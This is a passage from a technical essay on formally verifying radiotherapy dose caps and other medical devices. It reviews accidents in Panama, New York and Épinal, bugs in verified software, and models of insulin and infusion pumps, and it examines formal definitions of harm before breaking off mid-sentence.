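IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes how 28 patients at the National Oncology Institute received overdoses between August 2000 and March 2001. The treatment machine worked correctly throughout. It was a cobalt unit, which exposes the patient to a radioactive source for a set time. The overdoses resulted from how staff used the separate planning program that calculated this time.

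Doctors shield healthy tissue with metal blocks, and a physicist traces the outline of each block into the planning program. The program accepted at most four blocks per field, but one doctor wanted five. The physicists found they could enter several blocks as one by tracing a loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. The program calculated the treatment time essentially correctly if they traced the loops in opposite directions, but if they traced both in the same direction, it underestimated the dose deep in the body by half, so the treatment time roughly doubled. The diagram on the screen looked correct in both cases.

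In the main part of their treatment, the 28 patients received between 2.6 and 4.8 Gy per session, compared with the usual 2 Gy or so. Late damage to the intestine rises faster than the dose per session, so the investigators converted each total into the dose that would do the same damage in sessions of 2 Gy. If D is the total dose and d the dose per session, the equivalent is

D × (d + 3) / (2 + 3),

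where 3 is a value in grays that describes how sensitive the intestine is to larger sessions. One patient received 20 sessions of 4.83 Gy, or 96.7 Gy in all, which is equivalent to 151 Gy. Eight of the patients had died by the end of May 2001, at least five of them probably because of the radiation.

A working cap of 2.20 Gy on the true dose would have cut short the sessions of all 28 patients. But a cobalt unit controls the dose with a timer, so the nearest equivalent is a cap on the time. The investigators checked the treatment times of ten other patients, and none exceeded 0.9 minutes per field. A cap of one minute per field would have stopped at least one field for 26 of the 28 overdosed patients. It would not have stopped any for the other two, although one of them was receiving 3.2 Gy per session. Engineers would also have to keep adjusting the cap as the source decayed, since its output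 fell from 1.85 to 1.73 Gy per minute in the six months to February 2001.

The planning program was the better place for a proof. Its manual states that the calculation gives the same result whether an outline runs clockwise or counterclockwise. If engineers had tried to prove this for every outline that the program accepts, the solver could have returned a double loop as a counterexample. But the manual also treats each block as a separate outline, and engineers who assumed this would probably have obtained a valid proof that did not cover the outlines the physicists actually entered. For that proof to be useful, the program would have had to reject every outline that broke the assumption.

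Testing had the same gap. In February 2001, during the overdoses, auditors tested the planning program on several fields, including one with a shielding block. The measured doses were within 2.1% of the prescribed ones, but nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks. Calculating one affected patient's treatment time by hand would have revealed the error, but the hospital did not make such checks.

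### New York and Épinal: wrong plans and missing doses

In 2005, a medical physicist at St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan was saving a treatment plan when her computer began to freeze. According to Healthcare Innovation's *The computer crashed, changes not saved, patient dies*, an error message appeared with an option to save her changes, and she chose yes. The program did not save them, and a doctor then approved the plan. The leaves that should have shaped the beam stayed wide open during three treatments before anyone found the error.

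A cap on monitor units would probably not have helped, because the ionisation chamber in an accelerator like this one sits above the leaves, so the count is the same whether they are open or closed. The property engineers proved in Seattle, that the machine's settings match the prescription, might not have helped either. If the stored plan contained no leaf positions, as seems likely, open leaves did not contradict it. Two simple properties would have caught the error: the plan the doctor approves is identical to the one in storage, and the beam stays off if a plan for a shaped beam lacks leaf positions. The software had the information to check both.

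The accident at Épinal, in eastern France, involved wedges, which make the dose stronger on one side of the beam than on the other. A wedge can be a piece of metal, or the machine can create a "dynamic wedge" by moving part of the collimator while the beam is on. The number of monitor units needed for a given dose depends on which type is used. Bourguignon (2021) reports that between May 2004 and August 2005, the hospital planned treatment for 24 prostate patients with dynamic wedges but delivered it in static mode, giving them 20 to 30% too much radiation. *L'accident d'Epinal* (2007) puts the overdose at 20% and the dates a year later. Guillaume Wack, who co-wrote the official inquiry, told the court that the whole affair came down to a box that nobody had ticked (*L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*, Le Quotidien du Médecin).

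A 20% overdose turns a planned 2.00 Gy session into 2.40 Gy, which is above the example's cap. But the machine counts monitor units, and the error was in the relation between those units and the dose. A fixed cap on units has to be high enough for patients whose treatment needs more of them, so it might well have allowed these sessions. It would have been more reliable to require the wedge mode at the machine to match the one in the plan, which the machine can check if the plan records the mode.

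A larger group of patients at Épinal received too much radiation because staff left the dose from routine position checks out of the calculation. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports 424 patients with overdoses of 8 to 10%, and *L'accident d'Epinal* reports 397 with about 10%. Overdoses of this size raise a 2.00 Gy session to between 2.16 and 2.20 Gy, just within the example's cap. That cap is too high for this kind of error, since a witness at the trial put the acceptable error in radiotherapy at 5%. A 5% cap would be 2.10 Gy, which is feasible with the earlier example's sensor and delays only if the threshold is between about 2.04 and 2.05 Gy.

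The definition of "delivered dose" matters as much as the limit. If the specification counts only treatment beams, the software can be proved to stay within the limit even though the dose from imaging goes uncounted. A machine that takes images with its own treatment beam can count that dose too, but only if the specification requires it.

The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, later listed dose measurements on the patient and a second, independent calculation of the monitor units among the practices to evaluate nationally. Both checks can catch errors that the machine and its planning software share, but they depend on people acting on the results. According to Bourguignon, doctors at Épinal played down the first symptoms in January 2005, and the national authorities did not receive a report until July 2006.

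### Later events and the limits of a cap

Radiosurgery delivers a high dose to a small target, often through a metal cone. The New York Times' *The Radiation Boom* (2010) found that systems made by Varian, often together with the German company Brainlab, had been involved in scores of errors and overdoses over five years. At a hospital in Evanston, Illinois, the equipment lacked features that might have prevented radiation from leaking outside the cone. The newspaper linked the problems partly to electronic components that could not communicate with one another after Varian redesigned its ordinary accelerators for radiosurgery. Each component could meet its own specification while nobody had specified how the components should work together.

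In 2024, a patient in Pennsylvania was due to receive 26 Gy in five sessions, each with four fields. Pennsylvania DEP's *Medical Reportable Events (MRE)* (2024) records that the collimator motor failed after the first field, so the patient received only 10% of that day's dose. The clinic delivered the other fields on the next working day. The treatment stayed within every dose cap. It would have violated a requirement to deliver the full dose by the end of the day, but no software could meet that requirement with a broken motor.

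A radiotherapy session can be correct in every respect the machine can measure and still be dangerous if the tissue received a large dose years before, perhaps at another hospital. A case that the French regulator ASN inspected in August 2024 concerned a patient's previous radiotherapy. ASN describes treating people who have already had radiotherapy as a growing problem.

The table sets out the judgements on each case.

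| Accident or event | Property that would have caught it | Does the machine have the information? | Would a dose cap have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler, 1986 | The beam is on only if the turntable fits the beam settings | Yes, if the switches work | No, the chambers were saturated |
| Therac-25, Yakima, 1987 | The same | Yes, if the switches work | No, there was no chamber in the beam |
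| Panama, 2000–2001 | The planning program rejects double loops | The planning program does; the cobalt unit does not | Only with a dose sensor; a cap on time would have missed some patients |
| New York, 2005 | The approved plan is the stored plan, and it includes leaf positions | Yes | Probably not, because the chamber sits above the leaves |
| Épinal, wedges | The wedge mode matches the plan | Yes, if the plan records it | Uncertain, because the conversion to dose was wrong |
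| Épinal, imaging | Every exposure counts towards the dose | Yes, for images taken with its own beam | Only a tight cap that included imaging |
| Evanston, radiosurgery | The beam opening is no wider than the cone allows | Only if it can identify the cone | No |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | The full daily dose arrives on the day | Yes, but it cannot repair the motor | No, the dose was too low |
| France, 2024 | The total includes earlier treatments | No, unless it receives complete records | No |

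In most of these cases, the machine or the planning software had the necessary information but no requirement to use it. This fits Leveson and Turner's observation that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. They say the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. The table also makes formal verification look more effective than it is, because the right property is easy to write once the accident has happened. Before August 2000, for example, few engineers would have considered that a physicist might trace five blocks as two loops.

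### Bugs in software that people had proved

Studies of verified software outside medicine provide more direct evidence because the programs they examined had proofs. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results, and others undermined the guarantee the proofs were meant to provide.

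Eleven of the bugs were in unproved code that connected the verified core to the operating system, the network or the disk. In one system, this code let duplicate packets through, although the proof relied on each packet arriving at most once. The Seattle safety case similarly depended on no packet being lost. A dose controller has this kind of connecting code wherever it reads the chamber, drives a relay or receives a prescription from another program.

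Three bugs were in the specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each client's request only once, so a program that repeated a request could still be proved to meet it. The omission of imaging doses at Épinal is comparable. Automation does not remove this weakness, since the vericoding benchmark also contained faulty specifications.

The remaining two bugs were in the verification tools. One let the tool report success even if the solver had crashed. Faulty tools are the rarest of these causes, but they are hard to notice because the engineer sees the same message as after a real proof. Planting errors to check that the tool catches them, as the Seattle team did, is a good defence.

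The proof of CompCert, the verified C compiler, relied on a false assumption about hardware. In a study published in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues gave randomly generated programs to many C compilers and compared the output. They reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, they found errors in parts that the proof did not yet cover, and they also found that it could generate an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The mathematical model of the processor placed no limit on that number, so the proof allowed it. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, exposing the error. A proof could miss the overflow of the 8-bit dose counter in the same way if its model placed no limit on the counter's value.

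### How well the proved parts held up

The same studies give the best evidence in favor of proof. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules computers use to reach agreement, although such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing a development version of CompCert and could not make it produce wrong code, although every other compiler they tested did. CompCert had none of the errors they found in the middle stages of the other compilers, where programs are optimised.

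Testing cannot show that no errors remain, and the three distributed systems were research prototypes. But the compilers were all tested on the same kind of random programs, so the difference between them is hard to dismiss. It suggests that a proof does remove the errors it is meant to rule out. In the Therac-25, those would have included the data-entry race and the one-byte counter error, and removing them would probably have saved the lives of the two patients at Tyler.

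Once a proof exists, testing is probably most useful at the boundary between proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this boundary that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. On a therapy machine, the corresponding tests would saturate the chamber, delay the relay, interrupt the saving of a plan, and enter prescriptions in ways the manual does not describe.

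## How far can a proof follow a dose into the patient's body?

The dose cap limits a number stored in the machine, but the patient's safety depends on what happens in the body. Engineers have tried to extend proofs toward the body, mostly for devices that pump drugs or filter blood. The properties they have studied concern pump settings, the fluid that enters the patient, the position of a tumour, and the level of sugar or painkiller in the blood. The closer a property is to the patient's health, the harder its assumptions are to check.

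### The settings of an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate until it has delivered a set volume. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls (Lee, 2011, *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation*). The FDA and its partners, including the University of Pennsylvania, have since developed safety models and requirements that manufacturers can adapt to verify their own pumps.

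One of these models describes a pain pump, which gives a steady base dose and lets the patient press a button for an extra one. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) translated the model by hand into a form that a model checker could read. It had more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They then compared it with 97 safety requirements.

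The requirement closest to a dose cap is that the pump must raise an alarm and ask for new settings if the programmed rate or volume is outside the limits stored for the drug. Kim and colleagues include it among the requirements that a model checker can verify. It restricts only the numbers a nurse enters, so the patient can still receive too much if the motor runs fast or the reservoir holds a solution twice as strong as labeled.

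The team verified 20 of the 97 requirements. For another 23, the model lacked the necessary detail. Another 31 were impractical to verify formally but could be checked on a finished pump. The remaining 23 were too vague or concerned the pump's surroundings. One of the vague ones requires "minimal" interruptions at low flow without defining "minimal".

Some of the 20 requirements also became weaker when they were translated into formal properties. The original list requires an alarm when the calculated volume in the reservoir falls to a certain level. But the team had not modelled the component that calculates the volume, so they proved only that the alarm follows once this component reports a low volume. If the component miscalculates, the pump can run empty without an alarm and still satisfy the proved property.

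A tool then generated C code from the verified model, and the team wrote code to connect it to a used pump's hardware. They tested the result but did not prove it correct. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in this kind of connecting code.

A proof about settings can also depend on what clinicians do. Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of User Interface Software*, modelled a commercial pump from its manuals and the device itself because they did not have its code. One FDA requirement is that changing a setting must take at least two steps, so that one accidental key press cannot change it. They proved this for the volume and the infusion time, but for the rate they had to assume that the clinician always locks it before starting the infusion. The pump displays a reminder to lock the rate, but someone still has to check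 whether the hospital's staff follow it.

### The fluid balance of an infant

Dialysis machines take blood from a patient, filter it and return it. In small babies, a slight imbalance between the blood taken and the fluid returned can be dangerous. The Newcastle infant dialysis machine treats babies who may have less than 100 millilitres of blood, and its circuit holds about 10 millilitres. The machine moves the blood with two motor-driven syringes.

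*Safety analysis of software components of a dialysis machine using model checking* (Harrison, Drinnan and colleagues, 2017) examines the software component that determines what the motors, valves and alarms do next. This component follows a table of 93 states and 30 events, which the team translated directly into a model. Their tool checked all 23 properties in 1.7 seconds.

The property closest to a fluid balance is that during dialysis, whenever one syringe moves forward, the other moves backward. This property concerns only direction, so it doesn't limit the difference in volume between the syringes. If one syringe moved 0.1 millilitres more than the other in every cycle, the property would still hold, but after 100 cycles the difference would be 10 millilitres, a tenth of the blood of a baby who has 100 millilitres.

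The first attempt to verify this property failed because the tool found a run in which the power went off and on again, one motor stalled, and the other syringe moved forward alone. The developers judged this harmless because the machine was resetting and not treating anyone. Every other exception also occurred outside dialysis, so the team restricted the property to dialysis, and the check succeeded.

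Another requirement, that every error must lead to an error state, needed more exceptions. It failed when the alarm was inhibited, during a reset, and in one start-up state. The team had also left a state off its list of error states. They weakened the property until it held. Weakening a property can hide a real fault, but here the people responsible for the device discussed each exception and recorded why they considered it safe. The value of the final property depends on those judgements.

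The results became part of the machine's risk log, a table that links each hazard to a measure against it and to evidence that the measure works. One measure against blood loss is that the valve to the baby may be open only during dialysis, and the evidence is the model checker's result. Harrison, Freitas and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Formal Techniques in the Safety Analysis of Software Components* that 47 of the log's 252 requirements relied at least partly on this analysis. The team submitted the analysis to the regulator alongside test data.

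The team found no major flaw in the machine. A separate analysis of its source code found eight potential bugs, two of which could have serious consequences if someone compiled the code for different hardware. The team did not prove that the software driving the motors and valves was correct. Separate hardware protects the baby against critical errors such as air bubbles and clots.

### A tumour that moves with the breath

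Similarly, in radiotherapy, a beam with the right dose can still miss a tumour that moves as the patient breathes. One remedy is a couch that moves to compensate. Krilavičius, Wan and colleagues (2012) modelled such a couch in *Specification and Verification of Radiation Therapy System with Respiratory Compensation using Uppaal* as a point moving at constant speed on a grid, with a delay between each command and the movement. They replaced the camera that would track the patient with a short list of fixed positions.

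The model checker confirmed that the controller always finishes its program and that the couch eventually reaches the last position. Both would be true even if the couch lagged behind the tumour for the whole session while the beam hit healthy tissue. Krilavičius and colleagues concluded that their model was insufficient because it could not represent realistic breathing, so they could not use it to calculate how much radiation healthy tissue would receive.

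### From insulin to blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it as a drug. An "artificial pancreas" combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose. The most urgent safety property is that glucose never falls too low, for example below 70 milligrams per decilitre, because very low levels can cause coma or death.

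The pump controls insulin, so a proof needs equations that connect insulin to glucose. A simple model of this kind, which goes back to work by Bergman, can be written as

dG/dt = −p₁(G − 120) − XG + M

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃J.

Here G is blood glucose and dG/dt is the rate at which it changes. J is the insulin in the blood above its background level, and X is how strongly insulin is acting at the moment. M is the glucose arriving from meals. Without extra insulin or food, this patient's glucose settles at 120. p₁, p₂ and p₃ differ from person to person, and a larger p₃ means the same amount of insulin has a stronger effect.

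The proof resembles the one for the dose cap. At G = 70, the first equation becomes

dG/dt = 50p₁ − 70X + M.

Meals never remove glucose, so M is at least 0, and glucose cannot fall below 70 as long as X is at most 5/7 of p₁. By the second equation, X cannot rise past that value if J never exceeds

(5/7) × p₁p₂/p₃.

If glucose starts at 70 or more and X starts within its limit, both conditions hold from then on. A cap on insulin therefore guarantees a minimum glucose level. With the illustrative values p₁ = 0.03, p₂ = 0.02 and p₃ = 0.00001 (time in minutes, insulin in microunits per millilitre), the cap on J is about 43.

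To cover many patients, the engineer has to assume a range for each of the three numbers and use the worst combination, which is the smallest p₁ and p₂ with the largest p₃. Doubling the largest p₃ halves the cap. A cap low enough to be safe for everyone might leave many patients with dangerously high glucose, much as an inaccurate sensor could leave no workable threshold for the radiation dose.

The example's equations also have no term for exercise, which lowers glucose. After a meal, patients need more insulin than a fixed cap for fasting allows, so a real controller has to raise the dose and allow for insulin that is still acting when the meal is over. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, report that insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start acting and can stay in the body for more than seven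 hours. The commercial systems they describe also had no drug to raise glucose again. The dose still on its way after the last safe reading can be several hours' worth of insulin, compared with 60 milliseconds of beam in the radiation example.

### What "verified" means when the model includes a patient

In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) studied a controller that switches between preset insulin rates as glucose rises and falls. They represented the patient with the Dalla Man model, a more detailed set of equations. Tools for models that combine equations with switching typically calculate a region containing every course the patient's glucose could take, given ranges for the starting values and other unknowns. If the region stays clear of dangerous levels, the property holds for every patient in those ranges.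 But the calculated region is usually larger than the true one, so with wide ranges it may overlap dangerous levels even if no modelled patient would reach them.

Researchers also use "verification" for something weaker than proof. In *In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, Sankaranarayanan, Bortz and colleagues simulated millions of patterns of meals and insulin doses on the Dalla Man model. They call this exhaustive, but meals can vary continuously in size and timing, so millions of runs can't cover every case.

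Both methods depend on how well the equations describe the patient. The FDA accepts a simulator that includes the Dalla Man model as a replacement for animal trials of new insulin controllers. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but not that it fits a particular person. Kushner and colleagues write that attempts to adapt such models to individuals have had limited success because the models contain many personal parameters, some tied to quantities nearly impossible to measure. The quantity X in the example belongs to a fictitious compartment of the body, and directly measuring insulin in the blood requires radioactive tracers. A person's sensitivity to insulin also changes over time.

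### Models learned from patients' records

Because of these difficulties, researchers have trained neural networks to predict glucose from patients' past glucose readings and insulin doses. Insulin lowers glucose, so Kushner and colleagues tested whether several such networks always predicted lower glucose when the insulin dose increased and everything else stayed the same. Their method calculates how a network's output can change over ranges of inputs, so it covers far more cases than a set of test patients would.

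Networks trained in the standard way violated the property even though their predictions were accurate. Patients often take a large dose of insulin just before eating, and the food then raises their glucose. Insulin records are reliable, but meal records are often missing, so a network can learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on this prediction might give more insulin to a patient whose glucose was already low.

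Kushner and colleagues also developed a way to train networks that respect the property with little loss of accuracy. This removes a dangerous error, but the property covers only the direction of insulin's effect, not its size. A network that predicted half the true effect would still satisfy the property, and a controller using it could give far too much insulin.

*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, addresses the size of the error with quantile regression, which estimates a level that a chosen share of outcomes should stay below. If that share is 95%, one outcome in 20 can still lie above the level, and a proof that treats the level as a firm limit does not cover those outcomes.

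### Painkillers and breathing

Opioid painkillers slow breathing, and an overdose can stop it. A closed-loop pain pump would monitor the patient with a sensor, such as a finger clip that measures blood oxygen, and stop the infusion when the readings worsened. The safety property to verify is that the drug never slows breathing to a dangerous rate.

The drug acts in the brain, which it reaches with a delay. If C is its concentration in the blood and E its concentration in the brain, a simple model is

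dE/dt = k(C − E),

where k describes how fast the drug passes between them. E always moves towards C, so it keeps rising after the pump stops if C is higher. Once the pump is off, C only falls. If both are below the dangerous level when the pump stops, E can therefore never reach that level. If C is already above it, E may still cross it several minutes later.

The finger clip measures neither C nor E, so the proof needs an assumption about how soon oxygen falls after the drug begins to suppress breathing, a delay that varies a great deal. A patient receiving extra oxygen can have a normal reading while hardly breathing. The dangerous drug level also depends on the patient's opioid tolerance and any other sedatives in use.

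A property about the body is much easier to enforce if a sensor measures the dangerous quantity directly and the machine can remove the danger at once. Harrison, Masci and colleagues cite an example from laser surgery, where the oxygen level in the patient's windpipe must stay below a threshold while the laser is on. A controller can read that level and switch off the laser without having to predict how a drug will spread.

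### Checking the assumptions

The table gives a property for each kind of device, the main assumptions it adds, and ways to check them. The couch property is the one clinics would want, but Krilavičius and colleagues could not yet state it in their model.

| Device | Property | Assumptions it adds | How to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Settings outside the drug's limits raise an alarm | The limits are suitable, the drug has its labelled strength, and the motor delivers the set rate | Have a pharmacist review the limits, test the drug's strength, and weigh the fluid delivered |
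| Infant dialysis machine | During dialysis, the syringes move in opposite directions | The syringes move matching volumes and nothing leaks | Weigh the fluid going in and out in long trial runs |
| Moving couch | The tumour stays inside the beam | The camera's marker moves with the tumour, and the couch keeps up with the patient's breathing | Compare the marker with X-ray images, and replay recorded breathing |
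| Insulin pump | Glucose stays above 70 | The equations and ranges fit the patient, including during meals and exercise | Compare predictions with the patient's own readings over weeks |
| Closed-loop pain pump | The drug never slows breathing dangerously | The sensor shows trouble early enough, and the dangerous level is known | Measure breathing directly in supervised trials |

The proof requires data on the extremes, but the data on patients come mostly from ordinary conditions, because nobody can ethically lower a patient's glucose to 40 mg/dL to find out whether the assumed range was right. With a motor, an engineer can run thousands of bench tests and deliberately push it past its limits.

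### A patient outside the range

Suppose engineers have proved that an insulin cap of 43 keeps glucose at or above 70 for every patient whose p₃ is at most 0.00001, and a clinic gives the pump to someone whose p₃ is 0.00002. If insulin stays at the cap, X settles at about 1.43 times p₁ instead of 5/7 of it, and without food the patient's glucose falls to about 49. This can happen even when the sensor and pump work perfectly and the proof is correct, because the proof doesn't cover this patient.

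The pump might detect that glucose is falling faster than the model allows and stop, but the insulin it has already delivered can keep acting for hours. Kushner and colleagues tested their networks on inputs increasingly far outside the range of the training data. Such tests can show where a model becomes unreliable, but they help less with this patient, whose glucose readings and insulin doses may each look ordinary even as the combination becomes dangerous.

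The engineers could extend the proof to a p₃ of 0.00002 by lowering the cap to about 21. This would protect the patient, but it would halve the insulin limit for everyone else, and the proof still wouldn't cover a person with a p₃ of 0.00003.

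## Why does the method not carry over to "does nothing life-threatening"?

The proofs about blood sugar rested on shaky assumptions, but they used a numerical threshold, 70 milligrams per decilitre. The requirement that "the machine does nothing life-threatening" doesn't specify one. The argument that formal verification cannot establish this requirement has five steps, some stronger than others.

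### Step 1: the same dose can treat or kill

No limit on the number of grays separates ordinary treatment from a fatal dose. Thirty sessions of 2 Gy aimed at a tumour, 60 Gy in all, are ordinary treatment, and Lehnert gives 70 to 80 Gy for X-ray courses. But according to Leveson and Turner, a single dose of 5 Gy to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it, so 4 Gy can kill too. A cap of 4 Gy on the total would end the tumour treatment after two sessions, and a cap of 60 Gy would allow a fatal whole-body dose.

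A proof needs a test that does separate them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives the general form of a safety property for a program P:

for every input x and every number of steps s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Viol(P, x, s) means that P has produced a violation after running on x for s steps, and a computer must be able to decide whether it has. For the dose cap, the computer only has to check whether the count exceeds 300. Nobody has written such a test for "life-threatening", so an engineer has no definition of a violation to give the solver.

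This step reveals a gap that engineers might be able to fill. "Delivered dose" had no exact meaning either until engineers gave it one. They could add variables for the irradiated region and the dose per session, then write a table of limits, but the table would need exceptions. Before some bone-marrow transplants, doctors irradiate the whole body with doses that could be fatal if no transplant followed. Whether such a session threatens the patient's life depends on what other people do afterwards.

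### Step 2: the program cannot read the facts that matter

Even with an exact definition, the program would have to apply it using its own sensors and records. Barroca and McDermid point out in *Formal Methods* that software can cause loss of life only through the equipment it controls. A proof about lives therefore has to connect the program's variables to a person's body, which is outside the program.

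People sometimes mistake a narrow property for general safety. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The researcher said this because the robot could avoid people, but it was only avoiding sources of heat. A proof that it never touches a heat source might be valid and still not cover someone whose thick coat hides their warmth.

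However, a program doesn't have to read a fact directly if a known relation connects that fact to something it can read. The 2% limit on the sensor's error connected its reading to the true dose. In laser surgery, the oxygen level in the windpipe directly indicates danger. So this step rules out proofs only where no firm relation exists. Doctors know the relation between dose and radiation damage fairly well for groups of patients, but individuals vary, and the machine may have no record of earlier treatment elsewhere.

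### Step 3: harm can pass through other systems and people

An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because both commands are variables in the program. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of valid, harmless-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. To state that property, the engineer would need the code of every server the messages might reach and a description of what would count as damage there. With the code, one could at least simulate the servers exactly, which nobody can do with a hospital.

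Components that are each safe can also be unsafe in combination. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that AI agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. In radiotherapy, for example, two machines might each provably keep a session at or below 2.20 Gy, but a patient whom the clinic mistakenly treats on both in one day can receive 4.40 Gy. The way people use a system can also make it unsafe. In Panama, the machine correctly delivered unsafe treatment times that resulted from how the physicists entered blocks.

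How much this step matters depends on what the system can do. A dose controller that can only open and close a relay has few routes to harm, and engineers can examine most of them, but a program with internet access has too many to list. Engineers can limit a proof to the system's boundary. *Containment Verification* (2026) does this for AI agents, with guarantees that cover the agents' actions and the system's state but not whether what the agents write is true.

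### Step 4: refusing to act can also kill

In the dose-cap example, one threshold could both limit the dose and let the machine deliver the prescription. With risks to life, there may be no choice that both limits the risk and lets the system do its job.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. Suppose a program must never choose an option with more than a 10% chance of death. Both treatments exceed that limit, and so does withholding treatment, which carries a 50% chance, so no program can meet the requirement.

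This step works only against rules that count every death. A rule that counted only the deaths the program's choice *causes* would allow treatment 1, because treatment 1 kills nobody. Writing that rule requires a definition of harm that separates causing a death from failing to prevent one.

### Step 5: a safe overestimate forbids nearly everything

When engineers can't calculate a danger exactly, they can overestimate it and still have a valid proof. In the dose-cap example, this only lowered the threshold from 2.20 to 2.15 Gy. Overestimating harm in general would restrict a program far more. Any message might trigger a bug that nobody knows about, so a program that had to rule this out couldn't send any messages.

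Medicine has the same problem. Richens and colleagues use a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole in which the effect of a dose follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so every dose has some chance of leaving a patient worse off than no dose, and a rule against any expected harm would forbid the drug entirely.

But in the same model, tolerating a little harm preserves most of the benefit. A dose slightly below the one that works best on average avoids 90% of the expected harm and loses only 2% of the benefit. The fifth step is therefore a strong objection to the words "nothing" and "never", but a weak one to a numerical limit on risk. Someone would still have to define harm and choose the number for such a limit.

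### Two cases for testing a definition

The three best-developed attempts to define harm formally can be tested on the same two cases, an overdose and a refusal. The overdose is the first Therac-25 accident at Tyler, which killed the patient. In the refusal, which is invented, a machine's safety software rejects every treatment plan for a patient with a treatable tumour, and the patient dies of the cancer.

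### Leaving protected conditions undisturbed

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, let people list the conditions that a program must protect. For a condition C, a plan satisfies the constraint dont-disturb(C) if, for every step of the plan,

C was true at the start ⇒ C is true after that step.

If C covers several objects, this applies to each of them separately. In their example, C is the condition that a file either still exists or has a copy on tape. A program ordered to free disk space may then delete a file only after copying it to tape, and must refuse the order if it can't. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that C be true again at the end, and a direct order overrides it.

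For the overdose, C could be "the patient is alive". The planner would then reject the fatal beam only if someone had listed death among the effects of firing at X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position. Weld and Etzioni require each action's description to list everything the action changes, so the people who write these lists have to foresee the danger.

The refusal satisfies the constraint because the machine does nothing. Weld and Etzioni assume that the program is the only cause of change, so their model cannot represent a tumour growing or the patient dying of cancer. They also assume complete information and fully predictable effects. They considered extending the constraints so that the program would prevent harm by others, but warned that such a program might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

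Because the constraint applies only if "C was true at the start", it can fail to protect the radiotherapy patients in most danger. Suppose C is "the spinal cord has received less than 45 Gy", and a patient arrives whose cord received 50 Gy at another hospital. C is already false, so the machine can add more dose without violating the constraint. Weld and Etzioni had a good reason to word the constraint this way, since it ensures that no set of constraints can contradict itself. An engineer could add a separate condition for every level of dose, but that would forbid any further dose to the cord.

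They also considered having the program prove each action harmless before taking it. They called this elegant but computationally intractable, and chose their narrower constraints partly because a planner can check them quickly.

### Comparing the outcome with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a common definition in philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. If U is how good an outcome is for the patient, the harm is

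the average of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)),

taken over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum keeps benefits from cancelling harms.

In their example, the default is no treatment, and survival is valued at 1 and death at 0. Half of the patients would have survived untreated, and treatment 2 kills a fifth of these, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. This matches doctors' preference for treatment 1, even though survival is the same under both treatments.

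To apply the definition to the two test cases, suppose that 30% of such patients survive without treatment, 80% survive with the correct treatment, and none survive the overdose.

| Default action | Expected harm of the overdose | Expected harm of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct treatment | 0.8 | Between 0.5 and 0.7 |

The overdose is harmful under both defaults. The refusal is harmless under the first default, because refusing is the default action, and very harmful under the second.

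The last cell gives a range because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A trial can establish the 30% and 80% survival rates, but not how many patients the treatment saves or kills. If it never kills anyone who would have survived without it, it saves 50% of patients. If it kills 20% of patients who would otherwise have survived, it must save 70% to reach the same total. Both possibilities fit the trial results. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the causal model is known, but they also discuss how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when it is not.

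One could avoid this difficulty by defining harm through average effects, which trials can measure. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) lists this as one of the two main approaches. But *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action that is better on average can still harm a large share of individuals if its effects vary widely.

The property that would have exposed the fault in Panama, that a clockwise and a counterclockwise outline give the same result, also compares two runs, so comparing runs is not an obstacle in itself. An engineer can compute both of those runs from the code, but for a patient, one of the two runs never happens, and there is no code to compute it from.

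### Comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and d is the default value. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

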